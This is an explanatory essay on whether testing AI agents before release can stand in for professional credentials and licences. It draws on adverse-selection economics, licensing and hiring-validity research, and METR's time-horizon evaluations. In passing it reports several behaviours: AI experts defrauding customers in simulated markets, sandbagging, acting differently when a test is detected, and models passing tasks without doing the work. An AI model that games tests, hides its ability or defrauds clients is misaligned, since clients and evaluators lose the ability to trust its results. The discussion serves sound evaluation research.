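# Testing AI agents before release as a substitute for professional credentials and licences

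## What problem do credentials solve, and does hiring an AI agent pose the same one?

A credential is attested evidence of a person's competence, such as a degree or a certificate. Patients, litigants and house buyers rely on credentials because they cannot judge a surgeon, a barrister or a surveyor by watching them work. Many of these occupations also require a licence, which is legal permission to offer the service. The authority that grants a licence can withdraw it. Clients also look at a provider's track record, the observed results of past work.

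Clients now give AI agents some of the work that credentialed professionals do. An agent is a trained model, usually a large language model, plus a scaffold, the software (instructions, tools, memory, permissions) that lets it carry out a task from start to finish. It has no degree, and no professional body can remove it from a register. The proposed substitute is to test the model before release, both for what it can do and for how it tends to behave, and to certify it based on the results. How well this would replace credentials depends partly on whether an agent's client faces the same problem as a surgeon's patient. Economists have been able to describe the patient's problem fairly precisely since the 1970s.

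### The market for lemons

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) takes used cars as its example. Someone who has owned and driven a car for a while has a good idea whether it is sound or a lemon (a defective car), but a buyer does not. Sound cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which is a much better deal for owners of lemons than for owners of sound cars.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, reduces his argument to goods of two qualities. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose half the cars are sound. A sound car is worth $6,000 to a buyer and $5,000 to its owner, and a lemon is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,000 to its owner. Every sale would create $1,000 of gain to share. But a buyer who cannot tell the cars apart will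 offer at most the average, $4,000, so owners of sound cars keep them. Once buyers realise that only lemons remain on offer, they will pay no more than $2,000, and nobody collects the gain from selling a sound car. At these prices, sound cars sell only if lemons make up a quarter of the stock or less, because otherwise the average offer falls below $5,000.

This is adverse selection, a market failure in which buyers cannot tell good providers from bad ones before hiring, so bad ones are over-represented. Akerlof also showed that it can destroy a market. In his example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and 50% more to a buyer. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only three quarters of p to buyers, so they refuse to pay p. This happens at every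 price, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, and brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate. He also included the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers, as well as the high-school diploma, the doctorate and "even the Nobel Prize".

### Hidden conduct, and work the client cannot judge

Even after choosing a good provider, a client faces moral hazard, the risk that the provider acts against the client's interest in ways the client cannot see, as when a lawyer pads the billable hours. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets*, put adverse selection and moral hazard into one small model. A provider has a type θ, which stands for ability, and chooses an action a, which stands for effort. Together with some luck,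 these produce a result Z(θ, a). The client sees neither θ nor a, and so can base payment only on Z. Adverse selection arises because the client cannot see θ, and moral hazard because the client cannot see a. A degree bears only on ability, while a licence bears a little on both ability and effort, because the holder can lose it through misconduct.

That model is optimistic in assuming that the client observes the result. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, with wine, which the buyer can judge after drinking it. With credence goods, the buyer cannot judge the quality even after use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define them as goods and services where the expert knows more about the quality a consumer needs than the consumer does. A mechanic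 who replaces an engine that only needed adjusting has overtreated, but the car runs and its owner notices nothing wrong. A provider can also undertreat, by doing a cheap job where the case needed an expensive one, or overcharge, by billing for work never done.

There is some evidence for such worries. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's family member. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in health and in willingness to have surgery, so overtreatment may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts.

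Track records are particularly uninformative for credence goods. A customer can report in a review that the car runs, but can't tell whether it needed a new engine. Someone able to judge the work has to inspect it, which is the strongest argument for examinations and professional bodies.

Many tasks that clients might give an AI agent fall in the same class, such as writing a tax opinion or reviewing code for security. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) sorts the properties of AI systems by how well outsiders can see them. Bias and safety against rare threats are "credence attributes", which outsiders can identify only over many observations or at great cost. How thoroughly a developer tested its system is a "Potemkin attribute", which outsiders cannot identify without inside information. Polished output doesn't help the client judge competence much either. Lovén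 (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, that institutions long relied on competent-looking output as a sign of competence, and that AI has made this sign unreliable by making plausible output easy to produce.

### Signals, screens and kinds of evidence

Clients can still infer quality they cannot observe directly. The informed party can signal its quality by taking a step that requires money, time or effort, or the uninformed party can screen for it by setting a test or by offering a menu of options and seeing which one the other party chooses.

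In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a signal is worth believing. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Schooling raises nobody's output, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5 units, a less productive worker who met it would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without schooling. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers therefore get the schooling, and the same is true for any threshold between 1 and 2. This result depends on the difference in cost, because if schooling cost both groups the same, they would buy the same amount and employers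 would learn nothing from it.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, started with the side that lacks information. Insurers in their model cannot see which customers are accident-prone, so they offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a lower one. Customers who expect accidents choose full cover and careful customers accept partial cover, so insurers can infer each customer's risk from the choice. The careful customers lose out because they go without full insurance, much as Spence's able workers pay for schooling that does not raise their output.

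In practice, credentials combine signalling with screening. A medical student gives up years, which is a signal, and sits examinations that other people set, which is a screen. A degree attests that someone completed a course of study, perhaps decades ago. A certificate attests, in the definition that Cihon and colleagues use, that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria, so it can apply to a model as readily as to an accountant. People can often practise without either, but a licence is a legal requirement. Lovén points out that only a licensed physician may prescribe, however much of the diagnosis came from software. Whether licensing keeps poor practitioners out is an empirical question. A track record comes from the work itself and needs no issuer, but newcomers, including newly released models, don't have one.

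### Who knows how good an AI agent is?

Testing before release takes two forms. The first, a capability evaluation, tests what a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. They might give a bookkeeping agent the usual accounting software and a ledger with planted errors, then count the errors it finds. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or training that evaluators use to bring out the model's full capability.

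A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. Evaluators might give the same bookkeeping agent a ledger that will not balance and a tight deadline, then record how often it reports the gap and how often it invents an entry to close it. An agent that scores very well at finding errors can still do badly on this test.

In the terms of Zhang and colleagues' model, a capability evaluation is meant to measure θ and a propensity evaluation is meant to measure a. With a human provider, a is hard to test in advance because the person chooses it afresh on the job. A model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) already has its tendencies before it is hired, so part of what would be moral hazard in a person becomes a hidden trait that evaluators can at least look for beforehand. Experiments with simulated expert markets suggest the same. *From Digital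 Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that AI experts always defrauded customers where the market's rules left fraud profitable, unless the experimenters had explicitly given them social preferences (a concern for other people's payoffs). The AI experts' conduct followed their specification, which someone could in principle have examined in advance. These evaluations do not cover the incentives of the firm behind the agent. Many firms charge by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, and Zhang and colleagues note that such contracts reward needlessly long answers.

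Clients hiring an AI agent are in a position close to that of used-car buyers. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants made decisions over ten rounds, such as whether a hotel review was deceptive, and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. Participants who saw no information about quality delegated too little when lemons were scarce and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from round to round. Showing participants each system's accuracy score, but not a second score for how well it generalised, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Those who saw both scores avoided the lemons but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Because the experimenters fixed the share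 of lemons, the study tests how buyers choose when they lack information about quality, but not whether good sellers would leave the market.

Akerlof's mechanism depends on sellers of better goods leaving the market, which requires them to know the quality of what they sell. For an AI agent, it is far from obvious who that informed seller would be.

The developer is the party most likely to know how good an agent is, because it has the training data, the internal test results and the complaints about earlier versions. Erlei and colleagues observe that providers generally have an incentive to publish favourable information and hide the rest. To the extent that the developer knows the agent's quality, it is in the same position as the car's owner, and a test by outsiders is screening in the ordinary sense.

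The information might also be in the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent knows its own type imperfectly but can learn about it through costly internal experiments, so its estimate is generally more accurate than its public reputation. They offer no measurements to support this assumption. If it holds even in part, evaluating a model differs from inspecting a car, because a car does not respond to being inspected. A model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging) or behave differently when it detects a test (evaluation awareness). Human candidates also respond to examinations, but a law student seldom gains anything by failing the bar exam.

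It may also be that neither the developer nor the buyer knows how an agent will behave. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They train it on data and then find out what it does, and they are often unsure how it will act in situations they have not tried. Akerlof also considered this case and found that trade goes on when buyers and sellers are equally uncertain. With the invented car prices, an owner who does not know whether the car is sound values it at $3,000, the average of $1,000 and $5,000, while a buyer values it at $4,000. Any price in between suits both, so no sound car leaves the market. The term "adverse selection" fits such a market only loosely, because no informed seller is doing the selecting. A menu of contracts like Rothschild and Stiglitz's would not help either, because it works by getting people to reveal what they already know.

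When neither side knows the quality, a test can still help, but it creates information instead of revealing it. In the car example, even a lemon is worth more to its buyer than to its seller, so shared ignorance does no harm. An agent that botches a tax return, however, can cost its client more than it saved, so a test is worth running to prevent hires that should not happen, even if no one was concealing anything. Who sees the results matters as much as whether anyone runs the test, because a developer that keeps them to itself turns shared ignorance into the asymmetry that Akerlof described. In the car example, owners who privately learned that their cars were sound would no longer accept $4,000.

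### What a pass is worth

Whether the information was there already or the test created it, the value of a pass follows from the same arithmetic. Spence described hiring as a passage from prior to posterior probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(good | pass) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of good providers among those who take the test, s is the pass rate of good providers and f is the pass rate of poor ones. The formula accounts for both ways certification can go wrong: poor providers pass at rate f (false positives), and good providers fail at rate 1 − s (false negatives).

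In an invented example, 100 of 200 providers are good (π = 0.5). Of these, 90 pass the test (s = 0.9), as do 30 of the 100 poor providers (f = 0.3). Since 90 of the 120 providers who pass are good, a client who hires one of them has a 75% chance of getting a good provider, compared with 50% without the test.

In odds form, the rule says that the odds that a provider with a pass is good equal π/(1 − π), which depends on the market, multiplied by s/f, which depends on the test. In the example s/f is 3, so even odds become three to one. If good and poor providers pass a test equally often, s/f is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds, however hard the test is. If only one provider in five were good, a provider that passed the test in the example would have about a 43% chance of being good. A client could therefore rely on a genuine certificate from a fairly discriminating examiner and still probably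 hire a poor provider.

The formula applies to both a bar examination and a battery of tests on a model, so the two can be compared on s and f. But it assumes that "good" has a settled meaning. An agent may be good at finding errors in a ledger and poor at reporting them honestly, and in that case each quality needs its own test and its own s and f. The formula also assumes that f is fixed for a given test, which holds only if poor providers cannot raise their chance of passing without becoming better.

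## How well do degrees, licences and track records screen human specialists?

Licensing laws affect nearly 30% of American workers, including electricians, contractors and interior designers, according to *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Supporters usually defend these laws as a guarantee of minimum quality, which in theory can stop poor providers from driving out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. Most researchers who have looked for better service under stricter licensing have not found it, although their studies are poorly suited to detecting some of licensing's possible benefits.

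### How a minimum standard can revive a market

In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, Leland (1979) showed that the decline in quality Akerlof described occurs generally in markets where buyers know less than sellers, and examined minimum standards as a way to correct it.

In Akerlof's example of a market where no cars are sold, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. If an inspector bars every car of quality below L, owners of cars between L and p will sell at a price p. The average quality on offer is then (L + p)/2, which is worth 0.75(L + p) to buyers, so they will pay p as long as it is no more than 3L. If L is 0.5, cars of quality up to 1.5 sell at a price of 1.5. If L is 2/3, the price reaches 2 and every car that meets the standard is sold.

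The standard prevents some sales that would have benefited both sides, because a third of the cars fall below 2/3 and buyers would have valued each of these more than its owner does. Averaged over all the cars, the gain from trade is 0.44 per car, compared with 0.5 if buyers could see quality for themselves and zero with no standard. Leland reached a similar general conclusion, that minimum standards are usually not the ideal solution but raise welfare in a number of cases.

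Raising L above 2/3 only bars more cars from the market, since all the cars above that level already sell. At L = 1 the total gain falls to 0.375 per car, but the price rises to 2.25 because the average car on sale is better. Owners whose cars still qualify therefore gain from a standard that is too high for the market as a whole. Leland found that a profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In a real occupation, the shortage of providers would push fees up further.

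According to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises the model, Leland thought voluntary certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. Under certification, a client who wants cheap work and accepts the risk can still hire someone without the certificate.

The argument also depends on good providers having better alternatives than poor ones, so they are the first to leave when pay is low. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, instead assumed decreasing opportunity costs for suppliers, and no longer found that quality would generally be too low or that licensing would always be desirable. The example also assumes an inspector who never makes a mistake (s = 1 and f = 0 in the notation of Bayes' rule above), and no examining board is that accurate.

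### What researchers found when licensing was stricter

American states set their own rules for dentists, so Kleiner and Kudrle could compare strict and lax licensing in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* According to NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health*, they classed a state as heavily regulated if it passed fewer than 80% of candidates and had no reciprocity or endorsement rule, under which a board accepts dentists licensed elsewhere. They classed a state as lightly regulated if it passed more than 90% and had such a rule. They then looked at the teeth of young Air Force recruits and the states where each had lived. Tougher licensing did not improve the recruits' dental health, but it did raise prices. Kleiner and Kudrle (1992) had earlier found that higher failure rates deterred people from entering dental practice, which is one way tougher licensing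 can raise prices.

The condition of recruits' teeth depends on how good their dentists were and how often they saw them. If states with harder examinations had better dentists but fewer people could afford them, the two effects might cancel out. That would still be a poor result for the public, but it would not show whether a hard examination picks better dentists.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large American platform for home improvement services. According to the builders' magazine JLC, the sample covered more than a million requests posted in 2015 across hundreds of job categories. Because the platform displayed professionals' licences at varying times, the researchers could estimate how much a visible licence changed consumers' choices. A visible licence mattered little compared with reviews and prices. The working-paper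 version (Farronato and colleagues, 2020) also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more customers returning to the platform.

Customer ratings are fairly good evidence of quality for a job like painting a fence. They are weaker evidence for rewiring a house, because customers cannot fully judge the work even after it is done and may give five stars to an electrician who has left a fire hazard behind the wall.

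By 1999, 43 US states required prospective teachers to pass a certification test (NBER, *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality*, 2003). *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2003) used a national survey of schools and staff to estimate the effects of this requirement. It raised teachers' wages by 3 to 5% but had no observable effect on their quality. Angrist and Guryan suggest that the burden of preparing for and sitting a test may put off strong candidates in particular. In Spence's model, a credential signals ability because able people can obtain it more easily. If they also have more attractive careers to turn to, an extra hurdle can have the opposite effect. However, the study measured quality by teachers' educational background rather than their pupils' test results, so it shows only that the requirement did not raise teachers' other credentials.

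Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, followed recently hired teachers and their students in New York City's public schools over six years. On average, a teacher's initial certification status made only a small difference to students' test scores, but there were large and persistent differences between teachers with the same certification and experience.

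Suppose, to use an invented figure, that certified teachers are better on average by a tenth of the standard deviation among teachers within each group. If you picked one teacher at random from each group, the certified one would be better about 53% of the time. The comparison is flawed, though, because the uncertified teachers were people whom schools had chosen to hire. They may have had other strengths that made up for the missing certificate, in which case certification could be worth more among applicants than it appears to be among staff.

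The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) reports that a Mercatus Center review of nineteen studies across occupations found that licensing had positive effects on consumers in three, negative effects in four, and unclear, mixed or neutral effects in the other twelve. Both centres tend to favour lighter regulation, and the count gives small and large studies equal weight. Still, the dental, home-services and teaching studies found similar results.

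### What studies of average quality can miss

One good reply from defenders of licensing is that a licence makes people train. Unlike the schooling in Spence's example, a dental course presumably makes its students better at the work. Kleiner and Kudrle compared states that all licensed dentists. If the main benefit of licensing is that every dentist has trained, comparing pass rates will not reveal it, because the lax states have that benefit too.

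The other reply is that a licence is meant to keep out the worst practitioners. Suppose there are 100 practitioners with 1,000 clients each. Ninety-eight of them seriously harm one client in 1,000, and the other two harm one in 20. The two dangerous practitioners then account for 100 of the 198 clients harmed. If a board kept those two out and the others took on their clients, the number of serious injuries would fall by about half, to 100. But the share of clients not seriously harmed would rise only from 99.8% to 99.9%, so a study of average ratings would almost certainly find no effect.

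The second reply holds only if the board can identify the two. An examination may catch ignorance, but it is less likely to catch dishonesty or drinking. For those, the power to withdraw a licence later matters more. The studies above do not show whether boards exclude dangerous practitioners, but they are evidence against the claim that making an already demanding licence harder to get improves the ordinary service a client receives.

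### How well employers can predict performance

Employers also have to choose people whose quality they can't see, but they see more of the results than a patient does. Psychologists have used employers' records to measure how well different selection methods predict performance. The measure is called a validity coefficient, and it is the correlation r between candidates' scores on a method and their later performance at work. A value of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

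Schmidt and Hunter summarised 85 years of this research in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), and their figures became the standard reference. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that many of those figures were too high. The table gives both sets of figures for the methods closest to credentials and tests.

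The last two columns restate the 2022 figures in terms of Bayes' rule. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores above the median has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of performing above the median. If we count an above-median score as a pass and above-median performance as good, the same calculation gives s/f, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is good.

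| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Chance that an above-median scorer performs above the median | s/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 1.8 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 1.7 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 1.5 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | 1.3 |
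| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | 1.1 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample is a piece of the job itself, such as a repair or a page of accounts. None of these methods comes close to the s/f of 3 for the invented test in the previous section, which would require a validity of about 0.71. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, calculated that combining six common predictors raises validity to 0.61, for which s/f is about 2.4.

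Degrees do not appear in the revised list. Plum, a company that sells hiring assessments, gives Schmidt and Hunter's figure for education as 0.10, which would make an above-median education barely better than a coin toss at predicting job performance. Plum has a commercial reason to play down CVs, and the figure is easy to misread. A correlation can only be calculated where people differ. Every surgeon in a hospital has a medical degree, so the degree's validity among surgeons can't be calculated, however much the degree matters. The low figure suggests that once people have met the entry requirement for a job, further differences in schooling do little to predict who will do it well.

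The methods at the top of the list tend to be specific to a job. Sackett and colleagues find that samples of the work do better on average than signs, such as general ability or personality, that psychologists judge to be relevant to it. An off-the-shelf test of general qualities costs less to set up but is somewhat less accurate.

Validity varies a lot between studies around these averages. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80% of validities between 0.18 and 0.66. At the bottom of that range, someone who scores above the median has a 56% chance of performing above the median, and at the top the chance is 73%. Some of the spread probably comes from how well each employer designed its interview. So knowing which type of test someone passed is not enough to tell how well the pass predicts their performance.

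Most of these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, accept that such ratings may leave out parts of good work. A supervisor who cannot judge a specialist has the same problem as a client. The 2023 paper also distinguishes maximum performance from typical performance. In a large US Army study in the 1980s, trained observers ticked off each step as soldiers carried out set tasks such as fixing a broken radio. Most soldiers probably did their best for that short time, so the exercise measured what they could do, which is maximum performance. Typical performance is how they worked unobserved over months, and it depends on effort as well as skill. A professional examination measures maximum performance, although a client mostly needs good typical performance. The distinction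 is close to the one between capability and propensity evaluations.

### The statistical correction in dispute

Much of the gap between the 1998 and 2022 figures comes from a correction for range restriction. Suppose a firm tests 100 applicants and hires the 50 with the highest scores. It can observe the performance of only those 50, whose scores vary less than those of all 100. The correlation between score and performance will therefore be lower among the 50 than across all the applicants, and the firm needs the correlation for all applicants for its next round of hiring.

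Statisticians can correct for this if they know U, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r is the correlation among those hired, the corrected value is

Ur / √(1 + (U² − 1)r²)

When a firm hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.60 of its original value, so U, the ratio of the original standard deviation to the reduced one, is 1.67. Correcting for this raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.40.

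That correction is right for that firm. But around 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job. Their employers had chosen them by another method, perhaps an interview, so their test scores are less bunched together than if they had been hired on the test. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the test and the other method correlate at 0.5 or less, and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired is at least 0.90 of its value among applicants. Correcting for that raises a correlation from 0.25 to 0.28 at most.

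Concurrent studies include no applicants, so researchers cannot calculate U from their data. Earlier researchers usually took U from the studies that reported it and applied it to all the others. In many of the studies that reported it, the employer had used the test to decide whom to hire. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they saw no sound basis for one. They acknowledge that this may leave some estimates slightly too low, but they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. Newer data also changed the estimates for some methods.

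*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects that range restriction can be present even when its extent is unknown. It cites evidence that the standard deviation among employees averages about 0.70 of the applicants' value for cognitive ability tests and about 0.90 for personality traits. If so, leaving out the correction lowers the estimated validity of ability tests more than that of personality tests. The paper proposes estimating the applicants' standard deviation, when it is missing, from national norms adjusted downwards.

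In their reply, Sackett, Berry and colleagues point to a 1984 meta-analysis that Oh and colleagues had cited against them. It found that the observed validity of ability tests was 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when employers did not use the test to hire, and 0.26 when they did. One would expect this pattern if range restriction were worst where employers used the test to hire.

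Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, say that the new ranking is misleading because it compares figures that include the correction with figures that do not. That seems a fair criticism of the order of the methods in the table, and I would not put much weight on job knowledge tests beating work samples, for example. On cognitive ability, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a figure of 0.22 after corrections, which is lower still. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue that the evidence supports continuing to use such tests.

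The dispute is heated but matters less for a comparison with AI testing. Even with the highest of the 1998 figures in the table, 0.54 for work samples, an above-median score would give only a 68% chance of above-median performance, and s/f would be about 2.1.

### Experience and results

Many employers ask for experience. In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of how well prior work experience predicts performance in a new job. Across 44 samples with 11,785 people, the correlation was 0.06. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when workers had just started the job. Van Iddekinge and colleagues explain the weak correlation by noting that having held a job does not show how well someone did it, and that what worked in one organisation may not work in another.

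A track record differs from experience because it includes results. Kane and colleagues found that teachers' classroom performance in their first two years predicted their later effectiveness more reliably than certification did. They recommended that school districts pay less attention to credentials, monitor new teachers closely and keep the effective ones, according to a press release from the Hoover Institution. Clients also seem to prefer track records to credentials. Farronato and colleagues found some evidence that consumers treat reviews and licences as substitutes, so a licence may matter most for a newcomer with no reviews.

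Track records work unusually well for judging teachers, because a teacher has a whole class of pupils every year, all the pupils sit tests, and the results arrive within months. In other professions, a track record can be badly misleading.

One reason raw track records can mislead is case mix, the difference in difficulty between one provider's cases and another's. For example, suppose two surgeons have 400 patients each. The first operates on 100 routine patients, of whom 1 dies, and 300 difficult ones, of whom 24 die. The second operates on 300 routine patients, of whom 6 die, and 100 difficult ones, of whom 10 die. The first surgeon has the lower death rate for both routine patients (1% against 2%) and difficult patients (8% against 10%). But 25 of her patients die in total, against 16 of her colleague's, so she looks much worse on the raw figures. Publishing those figures would also give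 her a reason to turn difficult patients away.

Track records can also include too few cases to be informative. Suppose a good surgeon loses 2% of patients and a poor one loses 4%. Over 50 operations of equal difficulty, the good surgeon has a 36% chance of losing nobody and the poor one has a 13% chance. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds that a surgeon is good by 2.8. That is better than any selection method in the table, but nearly two-thirds of good surgeons won't have a clean record. If the death rates were one in 1,000 and one in 500 instead, the chances of a clean record would be 95% and 90%, and it would multiply the odds by only 1.05. Fifty successes are therefore very weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, even when one provider is twice as likely as another to cause them.

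Track records can also miss mistakes that take years to come to light. A solicitor's mistake in a will may surface only when the client dies, and an engineer's error may go unnoticed until an earthquake, by which time either may have retired with an excellent reputation.

Even if track records are fair and timely, beginners have none, so their first clients bear the risk. New York's schools could find out who taught well only by giving beginners a class for two years. A school can accept that because a weak year of teaching is bad but seldom irreparable. A hospital that selected surgeons this way, without examining them first, would identify the dangerous ones only after they had harmed patients.

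## How are an AI agent's capabilities and propensities tested before release?

Clients of a newly released AI model have no track record to judge it by, so they depend on capability and propensity evaluations, which follow different procedures. One example of capability testing is the time horizon. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests advanced models, explains it in detail in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

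### From a claim to a score

An evaluation starts with a claim precise enough to test. "This agent is good at programming" is too vague because it doesn't specify which tasks, how good or which agent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what evaluators should specify about the system under test, including the model's name and version, its settings, its tools and its budget of tokens or queries. The result applies only to the certified version, meaning that exact combination of weights, scaffold and settings. The same weights with a better search tool might score quite differently.

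METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The next step is to build the tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Each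 task is self-contained, and software can check whether it was completed successfully. These requirements make scoring easy but exclude a lot of professional work.

Some tasks turn out to be faulty. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, it also removed 15 old tasks and revised 53, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily pass without doing the work.

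Evaluators also need a human baseline. METR hired professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to attempt the tasks. On the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues used 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded. They defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length would be two hours.

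These professionals had the right skills but did not know the project. In a separate check on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers did. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly what a capable new hire could do in two hours. Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the others.

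### Getting the model's best performance

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. To make the second less likely, METR first tries each new model on a small development set of tasks. There its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, which might include a tool that rejects the model's command format. They then run a larger, separate test set, with six attempts at each task. The sets are separate because adjusting the scaffold on the test tasks could inflate the score. Afterwards they check whether the model might have solved more tasks with more tokens.

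The scaffold affects some models more than others. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes under the old system to 6.0 under the new one, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Both models had significantly higher success rates under the old system, although the changes in horizon were small compared with the margin of error. On the enlarged set of tasks, the two systems gave almost the same horizons.

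A capability score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do, because the model was tested with a particular scaffold and someone else may later find a prompt or tool that lets it do more.

### Turning passes into a time horizon

Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at a level meant to represent human performance. They then fit a curve for each agent:

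P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. The formula is easier to use as odds of success, which are (h/t)^β. For example, a hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon and β equal to 1 has odds of four to one (an 80% chance of success) on a one-hour task, and one to four (20%) on a 16-hour task.

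Few clients would hire a bookkeeper who failed half the time, so the 80% horizon is closer to what they need. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For the invented agent, the same curve gives a 99% horizon of less than two and a half minutes, but that figure is unreliable. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

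The curve also averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A client whose work resembled the tasks it always failed would get very little from GPT-5, even if its horizon seemed long enough for the work.

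### How uncertain the score is

METR estimates the margin of error with a method called the bootstrap. Its analysts draw task families, tasks and attempts at random from those they have, allowing repeats, and fit the curve again. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729.

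The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon after counting all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task length. The 80% horizon, by contrast, almost doubled, to over two hours.

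Errors in the human times matter too. The tasks rated longest are likely to be ones whose length the evaluators overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated that correcting for this could lower those horizons by about 30%, but that the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. A client can reasonably use such a score to distinguish an agent with a ten-minute horizon from one with a ten-hour horizon, but not to choose between agents with horizons of five and seven hours.

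### When a model cheats on a capability test

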